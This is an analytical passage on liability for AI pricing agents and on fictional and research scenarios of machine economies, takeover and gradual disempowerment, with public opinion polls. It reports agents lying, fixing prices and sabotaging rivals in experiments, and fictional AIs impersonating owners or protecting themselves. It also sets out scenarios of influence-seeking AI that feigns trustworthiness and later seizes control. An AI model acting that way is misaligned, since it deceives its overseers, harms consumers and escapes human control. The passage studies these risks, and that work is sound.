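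Another proposal is to test agents before companies use them. Jain and Kiran (2025), in *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?*, want companies to disclose their agents' prompts and run simulations with many different wordings. They had two agents based on Google's Gemini choose how much of two products to make. The agents split the market completely after two rounds when the prompt asked for efficient production, but took five rounds to specialise partially when it told them to dominate the competition. Ten rounds with each prompt is limited evidence, but the result is consistent with the larger experiments in which harmless wording affected prices.

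A test shows only how an agent behaves against the rivals in the test. In the experiments described earlier, the same model set very different prices depending on who else was in the market. A company could get a more realistic result by testing its agent against its competitors' actual agents, but sharing them could reveal confidential pricing plans. Some models also recognise simulations, and an agent that passes may behave differently after its developer updates the model. Testing still seems worthwhile for catching obvious problems, so long as a pass doesn't protect a company from liability later.

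The most far-reaching proposal is strict liability, under which whoever deploys an agent pays for the harm it causes, even if nobody intended it or was careless. The European Parliament recommended this for high-risk AI systems in 2020, though not specifically for pricing. The Commission later proposed a weaker law based on fault and abandoned it in 2025. Under strict liability, courts would not have to work out why an agent chose its prices, and companies would have a reason to choose agents that compete.

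Strict liability for agents would require a new definition of harm, because tacit collusion is legal when people do it. Suppose two petrol stations charge the same high price, one through an agent and the other through a manager who watches the station across the road. Only the first would be liable. Its owner could avoid liability by having an employee approve every price the agent suggests, but drivers would still pay the same price. A court would also have to estimate the competitive price, and a company might have to pay for an increase that was mostly due to a rival's agent or to higher costs.

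### Market manipulation without a manipulator

Many laws against market manipulation, including the US ban on spoofing, raise a similar problem because they depend on intent. In the first criminal trial for spoofing, in 2015, a programmer testified that the trader Michael Coscia had asked for orders that would act like a decoy. The jury could infer from these instructions that Coscia had always meant to cancel the orders. If a learning agent discovered by trial and error that large orders followed by quick cancellations made money, there might be no such instructions.

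Dou and colleagues simulated planning agents that inflated share prices and sold to trend followers. These agents are a harder case because their trades were real. US law prohibits trades that raise a price for the purpose of inducing others to buy, but the owner of such an agent may have had no purpose except profit.

Regulators can sometimes penalise a firm for its agent's market manipulation without proving intent, although a criminal conviction usually still requires it. Recklessness is enough in many civil fraud cases, so a firm would be at risk if it noticed that its agent was spoofing and left it running. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation also defines manipulation partly by its effects, and covers orders that are likely to give a misleading impression of supply or demand.

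Regulators can also penalise firms for poor controls. After Knight Capital's software failed in 2012, the SEC fined the company $12 million because it lacked adequate safeguards against faulty orders. The SEC did not have to show that anyone meant to disrupt the market. A similar rule could require companies with pricing agents to keep records, set limits and respond to warning signs. It would be easier to enforce than a ban on tacit collusion, but a company could comply and still charge high prices.

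### The deployer and the developer

Under agency law, a company is responsible for what its representatives do within their authority. Software can't be a legal agent in this sense because only a person can. Courts generally treat it as a tool, which tends to make the company using it responsible for the results. Most US states also have laws that let programs form binding contracts even if no person reviewed the contracts.

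In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave him wrong information about a refund, rejecting the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A supplier that lost money because a company's agent invented a quote might likewise be able to claim for negligent misstatement, without having to prove that anyone at the company knew the quote was false. The Air Canada case was about carelessness, so it doesn't show that a company commits fraud when its agent knowingly lies to a supplier.

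Developers could in principle be liable under product liability law if their agent was defective, but this law is poorly suited to claims about high prices. US courts generally don't allow product liability claims for purely financial losses. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly includes software, but it compensates individuals for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for paying too much.

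A developer is more exposed under cartel law if it helps rivals coordinate, as RealPage allegedly did. The Court of Justice confirmed in 2015 that a consultancy could be liable for organising a cartel even though it didn't sell the cartel's products. A company that supplies a general-purpose language model is further removed from any coordination, since it usually doesn't know which of its customers compete or what they have told their agents to do. The deployer could try to recover its losses from the developer under their contract, but software contracts often cap the supplier's liability.

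## Stories and scenarios of machine economies, and what the public expects

Courts have decided few cases about autonomous agents. Most people's ideas about what such agents might do to an economy probably come from fiction, hypothetical scenarios and the news. These accounts differ on how fast the damage would happen, whether machines would coordinate, and whether anyone could tell who was responsible.

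### Machine economies in fiction

In Isaac Asimov's short story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), set in 2052, four giant computers called the Machines manage the world economy, one for each region. Then small errors appear. The steel industry produces 20,000 tons too much, a canal in Mexico falls two months behind schedule, and a mercury mine in Spain produces too little. Stephen Byerley, who heads the world government, suspects that opponents of the Machines are ignoring their instructions.

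The robot psychologist Susan Calvin thinks the Machines make the errors deliberately. Disobedience can't explain the errors, because the Machines expect some and allow for it. But with each error, an opponent of the Machines loses a job or some influence, and there is little other harm. Calvin thinks the Machines are protecting themselves because they have concluded that humanity would suffer without them. She has no proof. When Byerley asked a Machine about the errors, it replied only that the matter admitted of no explanation.

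Robert Harris's novel *The Fear Index* (2011) is set around the flash crash of 6 May 2010. Alexander Hoffmann runs a hedge fund in Geneva whose program, VIXAL, trades on signs of fear. Hoffmann receives a rare book from an unknown sender, and the payment turns out to have come from an account in his own name. The program has been impersonating him. It also drops the trades that protect the fund against rising prices, and makes a fortune when prices plunge. Hoffmann burns down the building that houses its computers, but the program keeps trading from somewhere else.

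Harris blames the crash on a single culprit with a purpose, whereas US regulators blamed several firms' programs reacting to one another. Asimov also explains scattered problems as parts of one plan. A single plan makes a better story than two pricing rules that happen to multiply each other's prices, but it may lead readers to look for a mastermind when agents cause trouble.

In Charles Stross's *Accelerando* (2005), a machine economy displaces humans without a mastermind or a declaration of war. Early in the book, the entrepreneur Manfred Macx keeps assets in a web of companies that are run by software and own one another, which makes the assets hard to seize. Decades later, artificial minds trade in a system called Economics 2.0, which is too fast and complicated for unmodified humans to take part in. The machines take the inner planets apart to build more computers, and the remaining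 humans have to move away.

### Optimising what is easy to measure

Several researchers have since written scenarios in which people lose control of the economy without a robot uprising. Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes two ways this could happen.

The first scenario starts from the fact that trial and error works best on goals that are easy to measure over short periods. A company can measure its profit much more easily than whether its customers are better off. AI that is very good at raising profit would at first do so by serving customers, but later it would increasingly manipulate them and influence regulators. People would notice and correct some of these problems. Eventually, though, the economy would become too complicated to correct without more AI, which would itself pursue some measurable goal. Many people would be getting richer in the meantime, so even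 experts would disagree about whether anything was wrong.

This scenario depends on people losing the ability to correct bad measures. The researcher Tobias Baumann objected that human organisations already focus on what they can measure, and that a more general AI should be able to pursue goals that are hard to measure. Christiano agreed that AI need not have this weakness, but thought it probably would, because machine learning mostly means trying many things and doing more of what works. Another researcher, Rohin Shah, expected AI to improve people's reasoning too, which would help them keep up.

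Some agents in Vending-Bench lied and fixed prices to get a high bank balance, but Andon Labs could still catch the lies.

In the second scenario, training keeps AI systems that perform well. A system that sought influence would perform well, because good performance would earn it more responsibility. If people gave more power to systems that seemed trustworthy, it would also have a reason to seem trustworthy, and it might do useful work for years. Then a war, natural disaster or cyberattack would make some automated systems fail, the failures would spread to others, and the influence-seeking systems would have more to gain from taking control than from cooperating.

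The scenario depends heavily on how often training would produce systems of this kind, which Christiano admits he does not know. The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that the most influential systems would have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they would have reason to police each other. Wei Dai, another participant in the discussion, replied that they could all rebel without much coordination, just as many Chinese military commanders became warlords at around the same time in the early 20th century. The agents in Kohli's simulated stock market also sold together without any agreement, though they were not seeking power.

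Ngo later lowered his estimate of the scenario's likelihood because it is so vague about what the failing systems would be doing. This vagueness also makes the scenario hard to test. The May 2010 crash fits the description of one automated failure setting off others, but it can be explained without hidden ambitions.

### The production web

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) centres on competition between companies. In the main story, software learns to do managers' jobs. Companies that don't use it fall behind, so nearly all companies adopt it. The most automated companies close deals faster and increasingly trade with each other, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from the companies outside it.

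Banks run by people are too slow for these companies, so the companies switch to digital currencies, and auditors lose the records they relied on. Consumers get plenty of cheap goods, which makes it hard to prove in court that the companies are doing harm. By the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on the companies too much to stop them. The companies eventually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

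Many digital currencies publicly record every payment, so the loss of records matters less than it may seem, although an auditor might still not know who controlled an account or why a payment was made. Critch also tells a version in which banks automate and governments demand detailed reports. Some countries then relax their rules to attract the companies, their economies boom, and the stricter countries give in. In a third version, software replaces engineers before managers.

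All three end the same way because competitive pressure is the main cause in each. Critch calls this a "robust agent-agnostic process", meaning one that tends to reach the same result whoever carries out each step. A harmless example is a group walking to a restaurant. The group gets there even if different people lead at different times, and anyone who wanders off usually catches up.

There are two answers to who was responsible in Critch's scenario. One is that many companies and systems each contributed, and none was the main cause. The other is that competition pushed people out. Critch thinks both are correct but suggest different remedies. The first suggests making each system care about people, and the second suggests reducing the pressure to compete.

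Christiano objected that the story doesn't explain why the companies' own shareholders do so badly. If an automated company stops serving its owners, its software is not doing what they want, and the obvious solution would be to fix the software. Christiano also argued that looking after people costs too little to put a company at a serious disadvantage. In his example, most investors save 99% of their income, while one saves 95% and spends the rest on people. He estimated that this investor's share of the world's wealth would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the savings rate, the share falls by only about 31%.

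Critch replied that people who care less about human welfare may automate sooner and gain an advantage, and that others then copy them. Christiano asked why caring less would give them an advantage. The two never settled this, and the experiments with pricing agents don't settle it either, though they show that competitive pressure doesn't always favour the worst-behaved agent. In Vending-Bench Arena, agents that proposed cartels usually didn't win.

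The researcher Carl Shulman objected that a few governments control most of the world's economic and military power and have invaded countries for far less than the threat of extinction. He argued that honest AI advisers would warn these governments in time to agree on limits. Critch still saw a 10% or greater chance that competing societies would gradually give up control until humanity died out, compared with about 3% at most for a takeover by a single system.

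### When institutions stop needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend a similar idea beyond companies in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can do the work and produce most of the culture, and the companies that own it pay the taxes, institutions lose a reason to respond to what people want, even if no AI system seeks power. These changes reinforce each other. For instance, companies that no longer need many workers can use their wealth to influence governments, and governments that no longer depend on income tax have less reason to resist.

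The argument relies most on the claim that institutions serve people because they need them. Countries that depend on oil revenue give it some support, since a government that doesn't need to tax its citizens can more easily ignore them. But pensioners do little paid work, and rich democracies still spend heavily on them, largely because they vote. People might keep their influence through votes and ownership even if nobody needed their labour.

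In a follow-up essay, *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025), Kulveit compares some of these answers to a shell game, in which the difficult part of the problem keeps moving. Someone who worries about the economy may assume that the state will redistribute the money, and then, when worrying about the state, may assume that voters will control it, without asking what would shape the voters' opinions. The warning is fair, but it doesn't prove that every safeguard would fail at once. Shulman's point about honest AI advisers applies here too, as long as people can get such advisers and governments listen to them.

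### The 2028 crisis and the sell-off in 2026

The scenario that reached the most investors is Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026). The investment research firm published it on 22 February 2026 with the entrepreneur Alap Shah, in the form of a memo from June 2028. By then US unemployment is 10.2% and share prices are 38% below their peak. The firm calls it "a scenario, not a prediction". It has five main steps:

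1. Companies replace office workers with AI and spend part of the savings on more AI.
2. The workers take jobs that pay less and cut their spending. One product manager goes from earning $180,000 a year to $45,000 as an Uber driver.
3. Companies that sell to consumers lose revenue, so they replace more workers.
4. Shopping agents compare every price, cancel forgotten subscriptions and avoid card fees of 2–3%. Businesses that made money from customers' habits lose it.
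5. Software companies default on loans, some of which life insurers hold, and people with excellent credit records start to miss mortgage payments.

The argument depends mostly on the link between the second and third steps. In one of the memo's examples, a company used to spend $100 million a year on employees and $5 million on AI, and now spends $70 million and $20 million. Its workers lose $30 million a year. AI suppliers get $15 million of that, and the company keeps the other $15 million or passes it on to customers as lower prices.

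Suppose the workers would have spent $27 million of the money. Total demand stays the same if the people who now receive it also spend $27 million, but falls by $17 million if they spend only $10 million. Citrini Research assumes that something like the second case would happen across the whole economy. It calls the result "Ghost GDP", meaning output that appears in the statistics but never reaches ordinary consumers.

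The trading firm Citadel Securities rejected this assumption in a reply summarised in Lichtenberg's *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (2026). It argued that higher productivity lowers prices, so people can buy more, and that the extra profits are invested, spent or taxed. It also argued that companies adopt new technology slowly, and that demand for computing power would push up its price until some workers were cheaper than AI. There were 11% more job adverts for software engineers in early 2026 than a year earlier.

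The scenario itself partly supports Citadel's case, because technology companies in it are still spending $150–200 billion on data centres every quarter, and much of that money becomes income for builders, electricians and chip workers.

The memo also estimates that losing 2% of white-collar jobs would reduce discretionary spending by 3–4%, and it puts white-collar workers' share of that spending at about 75%. If 2% of these workers, with average spending, stopped all discretionary purchases, the total would fall by only 1.5%. A 3–4% drop would require the job losses to fall on the highest earners, or the remaining workers to save more because they fear for their own jobs, and Citrini Research expects both.

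Citadel's objections are stronger against a collapse in demand than against a long period in which most people gain little. Lichtenberg describes the "Engels' pause" in late 18th- and early 19th-century Britain, when output per person grew while wages stagnated. Analysts at the Bank of America Institute saw signs of something similar in February 2026, with profits rising relative to wages.

Adoption of shopping agents is behind the scenario's schedule. In the memo, agents handle everyday shopping for most Americans by early 2027, but over the Black Friday weekend of 2026 they accounted for only a tiny share of Stripe's payments. The memo also assumes that buyers' agents would find the best price, but those in Magentic Marketplace mostly took the first offer. Sellers would have agents too, and many experiments suggest that sellers' agents could keep prices up.

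On Monday 23 February, the day after publication, the Dow Jones index fell 1.7%. Semafor's *Viral AI thought experiment drives tech sell-off* (2026) attributed the fall to the essay in its headline, but also mentioned tariffs. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) more cautiously suggested that this may have been the first dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction".

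Shares in several companies named in the essay fell much more than the market. The Edge Singapore reported drops of at least 6% for DoorDash, American Express and the investment firms KKR and Blackstone, and at least 4% for Uber, Mastercard and Visa. This suggests that the essay had some effect, because tariff news would not obviously affect these companies more than others.

But investors had other reasons to worry about AI that day. IBM fell 13%, which Oninvest's *A new wave of soft-apocalypse and fears over duties* (2026) links to new features in Anthropic's Claude Code. The investor Nassim Taleb had also warned of bankruptcies among software companies. Nobody can say how much of the fall each of these caused. Matching prices to news stories by the minute wouldn't settle it, because investors could have read several stories before deciding to sell.

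### How the accounts differ

| Account | How fast | How the machines coordinate | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The Evitable Conflict" | Small errors over months | They share one aim | Calvin infers it but can't prove it |
| *The Fear Index* | About a day | One program acts alone | The evidence points to the program's owner |
| *Accelerando* | Decades, then too fast for people to follow | They trade constantly | Software-run companies own one another |
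| Christiano | Years of drift, possibly ending in sudden collapse | No agreement needed | There may be no clear moment when things went wrong |
| Critch | Slow or fast, with a similar result | Companies trade with and copy each other | Many contributors, no main one |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Gradually | No agreement needed | Spread across companies, governments and culture |
| Citrini Research | About two years | Each company acts alone | Each decision looks reasonable |

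The stories by Asimov and Harris depend on hidden intentions, but most of the later scenarios do not. The later ones fit the evidence better in this respect, because neither the simulated sell-offs nor the order swings in supply chains came from a hidden plan.

The scenarios contain little about agents that make deals with each other at customers' expense, as Anthropic's pricing agents did. In the production web scenario, lawyers can't prove harm because goods are so cheap. A cartel of agents would at least charge high prices, which competition authorities know how to look for.

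A failure sometimes seems to have no single culprit only because records are missing, but the scenarios also tend to treat the lack of a culprit as a property of the economy. Knight Capital's failure was easy to trace, even though it operated in an automated market full of competing firms.

### What the public expects

Cave, Coughlan and Dihal (2019) surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,078 people in the UK for *"Scary Robots"*. They asked about eight common stories, which form four pairs of a hope and a fear:

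| Hope | Matching fear |
|---|---|
| AI helps people live much longer | People lose their humanity |
| AI makes life easier by doing the work | People become obsolete |
| AI provides entertainment and company | People grow apart |
| AI gives people more power and security | AI turns against them |

Respondents were more excited than concerned about only the first two hopes. The best-known stories were about automation, followed by the idea that AI would become more powerful than people. A quarter of respondents thought AI meant robots. Many felt unable to influence how AI would develop, because companies or governments had the power or because they saw technological change as inevitable.

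The survey took place before chatbots became popular, so more people could probably give a good definition of AI today. People still worry about AI's effect on work. In August 2024, the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 US adults and found that 64% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, compared with only 39% of the AI experts it surveyed.

A Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,446 US adults in August 2025 found that 71% were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently. In the same poll, 48% said the government should never use AI to choose the target of a military strike, 24% would allow it, and the rest were unsure. In a YouGov poll that summer, about four in ten Americans were at least somewhat concerned that AI could end the human race.

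These percentages don't show which danger people consider most likely. Someone can be concerned about extinction while thinking it very unlikely, and a question about military targets concerns what the government should do, not what will happen. All of these polls predate the agent experiments and security incidents of 2026, which may have changed opinions.

None of these studies measures whether people expect AI systems working for rival companies to collude, cheat or sabotage each other. The questions about jobs and extinction concern the threat AI might pose to workers and humanity, so they don't show whether people expect a shopping agent to make a bad deal with a seller's agent, or two petrol stations' programs to keep prices high. In a useful survey, respondents would read a description of such a case without words like "collusion", then say how likely they thought it was and whom they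 would blame.

### "Turf war" and "ruthless"

News reports about the 2026 experiments have described conflicts between agents as a "turf war" and the agents' business methods as "ruthless". Both terms suggest a motive that the experiments didn't clearly show.

Anthropic's agents sabotaged each other, but they started out unaware of one another and with incompatible instructions. The term "turf war" usually means that rivals know about each other and want the same territory. A reader who hears only that term would probably blame the agents, when the person who instructed them could have prevented the conflict.

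Calling one model in Vending-Bench more ruthless than another may be a fair summary of its conduct. But it is a poor explanation, because it describes the model's character and leaves out the goal it was given. The agents were pursuing the only goal their instructions set, and even Fable 5, which proposed cartels, refused to commit insurance fraud. The instructions can't explain everything, though, since models with the same goal behaved differently.

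Vending Times reported more plainly in its headline that AI models "collude, break deals". A reader can check these claims against the agents' emails without knowing the agents' goal. TechRepublic called the risks "profit-driven" in its headline, which at least indicates that goal.

Business journalists use violent language about people too. Lichtenberg wrote that Citadel Securities "demolished" the Citrini essay in a "blistering" report. Readers know this means one firm disagreed with another in writing. They have less experience with AI agents, so they may take similar language about them more literally.

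News reports can also make a scenario look like evidence. *The Day After 2* (Lawson, 2026) discusses an October report by the news site Axios that AI companies were rehearsing for the day after a major attack, probably a cyberattack, that they expected within 6 to 12 months. Lawson compares this to thirty years of warnings about catastrophic cyberattacks, in which the news media treated serious people's worry as a reason for everyone to worry.

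That is a good reason to ask what a scenario is based on, but people also rehearse for real threats, as companies do with fire drills. The fall in share prices after the Citrini essay may have persuaded some readers that its scenario was plausible, although prices fell partly because other people had read the essay.

### Robot war or economic drift

Researchers disagree about which kind of story misleads the public more. Some think images of robot armies distract people from slower economic harm. Christiano calls the sudden attack by a malicious AI a "stereotyped image" and expects failure to look different. People watching for killer robots may not notice a program that raises rents, or may decide that AI is safe because no robots have attacked.

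Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of this argument in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, they showed people news headlines about AI causing a catastrophe, about its present harms or about its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about present harms. Participants were much more worried about present harms than about catastrophe to begin with.

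This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the argument, in which people have a fixed amount of worry to divide among risks. It doesn't rule out other kinds of distraction. A few headlines can't reproduce the effect of years of films and news coverage, and lawmakers have limited time however much voters worry. The experiments also measured what people worried about, not whether they would recognise economic harm when they saw it.

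The 2022 essay *AI Risk is like Terminator; Stop Saying it's Not* takes the opposing view, that talk of gradual economic change makes AI sound too harmless. Shulman complained, for example, that the news site Vox seemed to have misread Christiano's scenario as one in which robots never seize power by force. Christiano replied that a robot takeover would follow, perhaps within about a year, but that people would already have lost control by then. His original post mentions automated police and armies that stop obeying orders, and says that the sudden version would probably involve "lots of obvious destruction".

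Several of the scenarios combine the two views, with economic change coming first and making an attack possible. An AI system that already runs companies, power grids or weapons needs much less force to take control than one that starts with nothing. The difference between the views still matters when deciding what to monitor. Price records and audits might reveal a cartel of pricing agents, but they would be of little use against an agent that broke into the computers holding those records.
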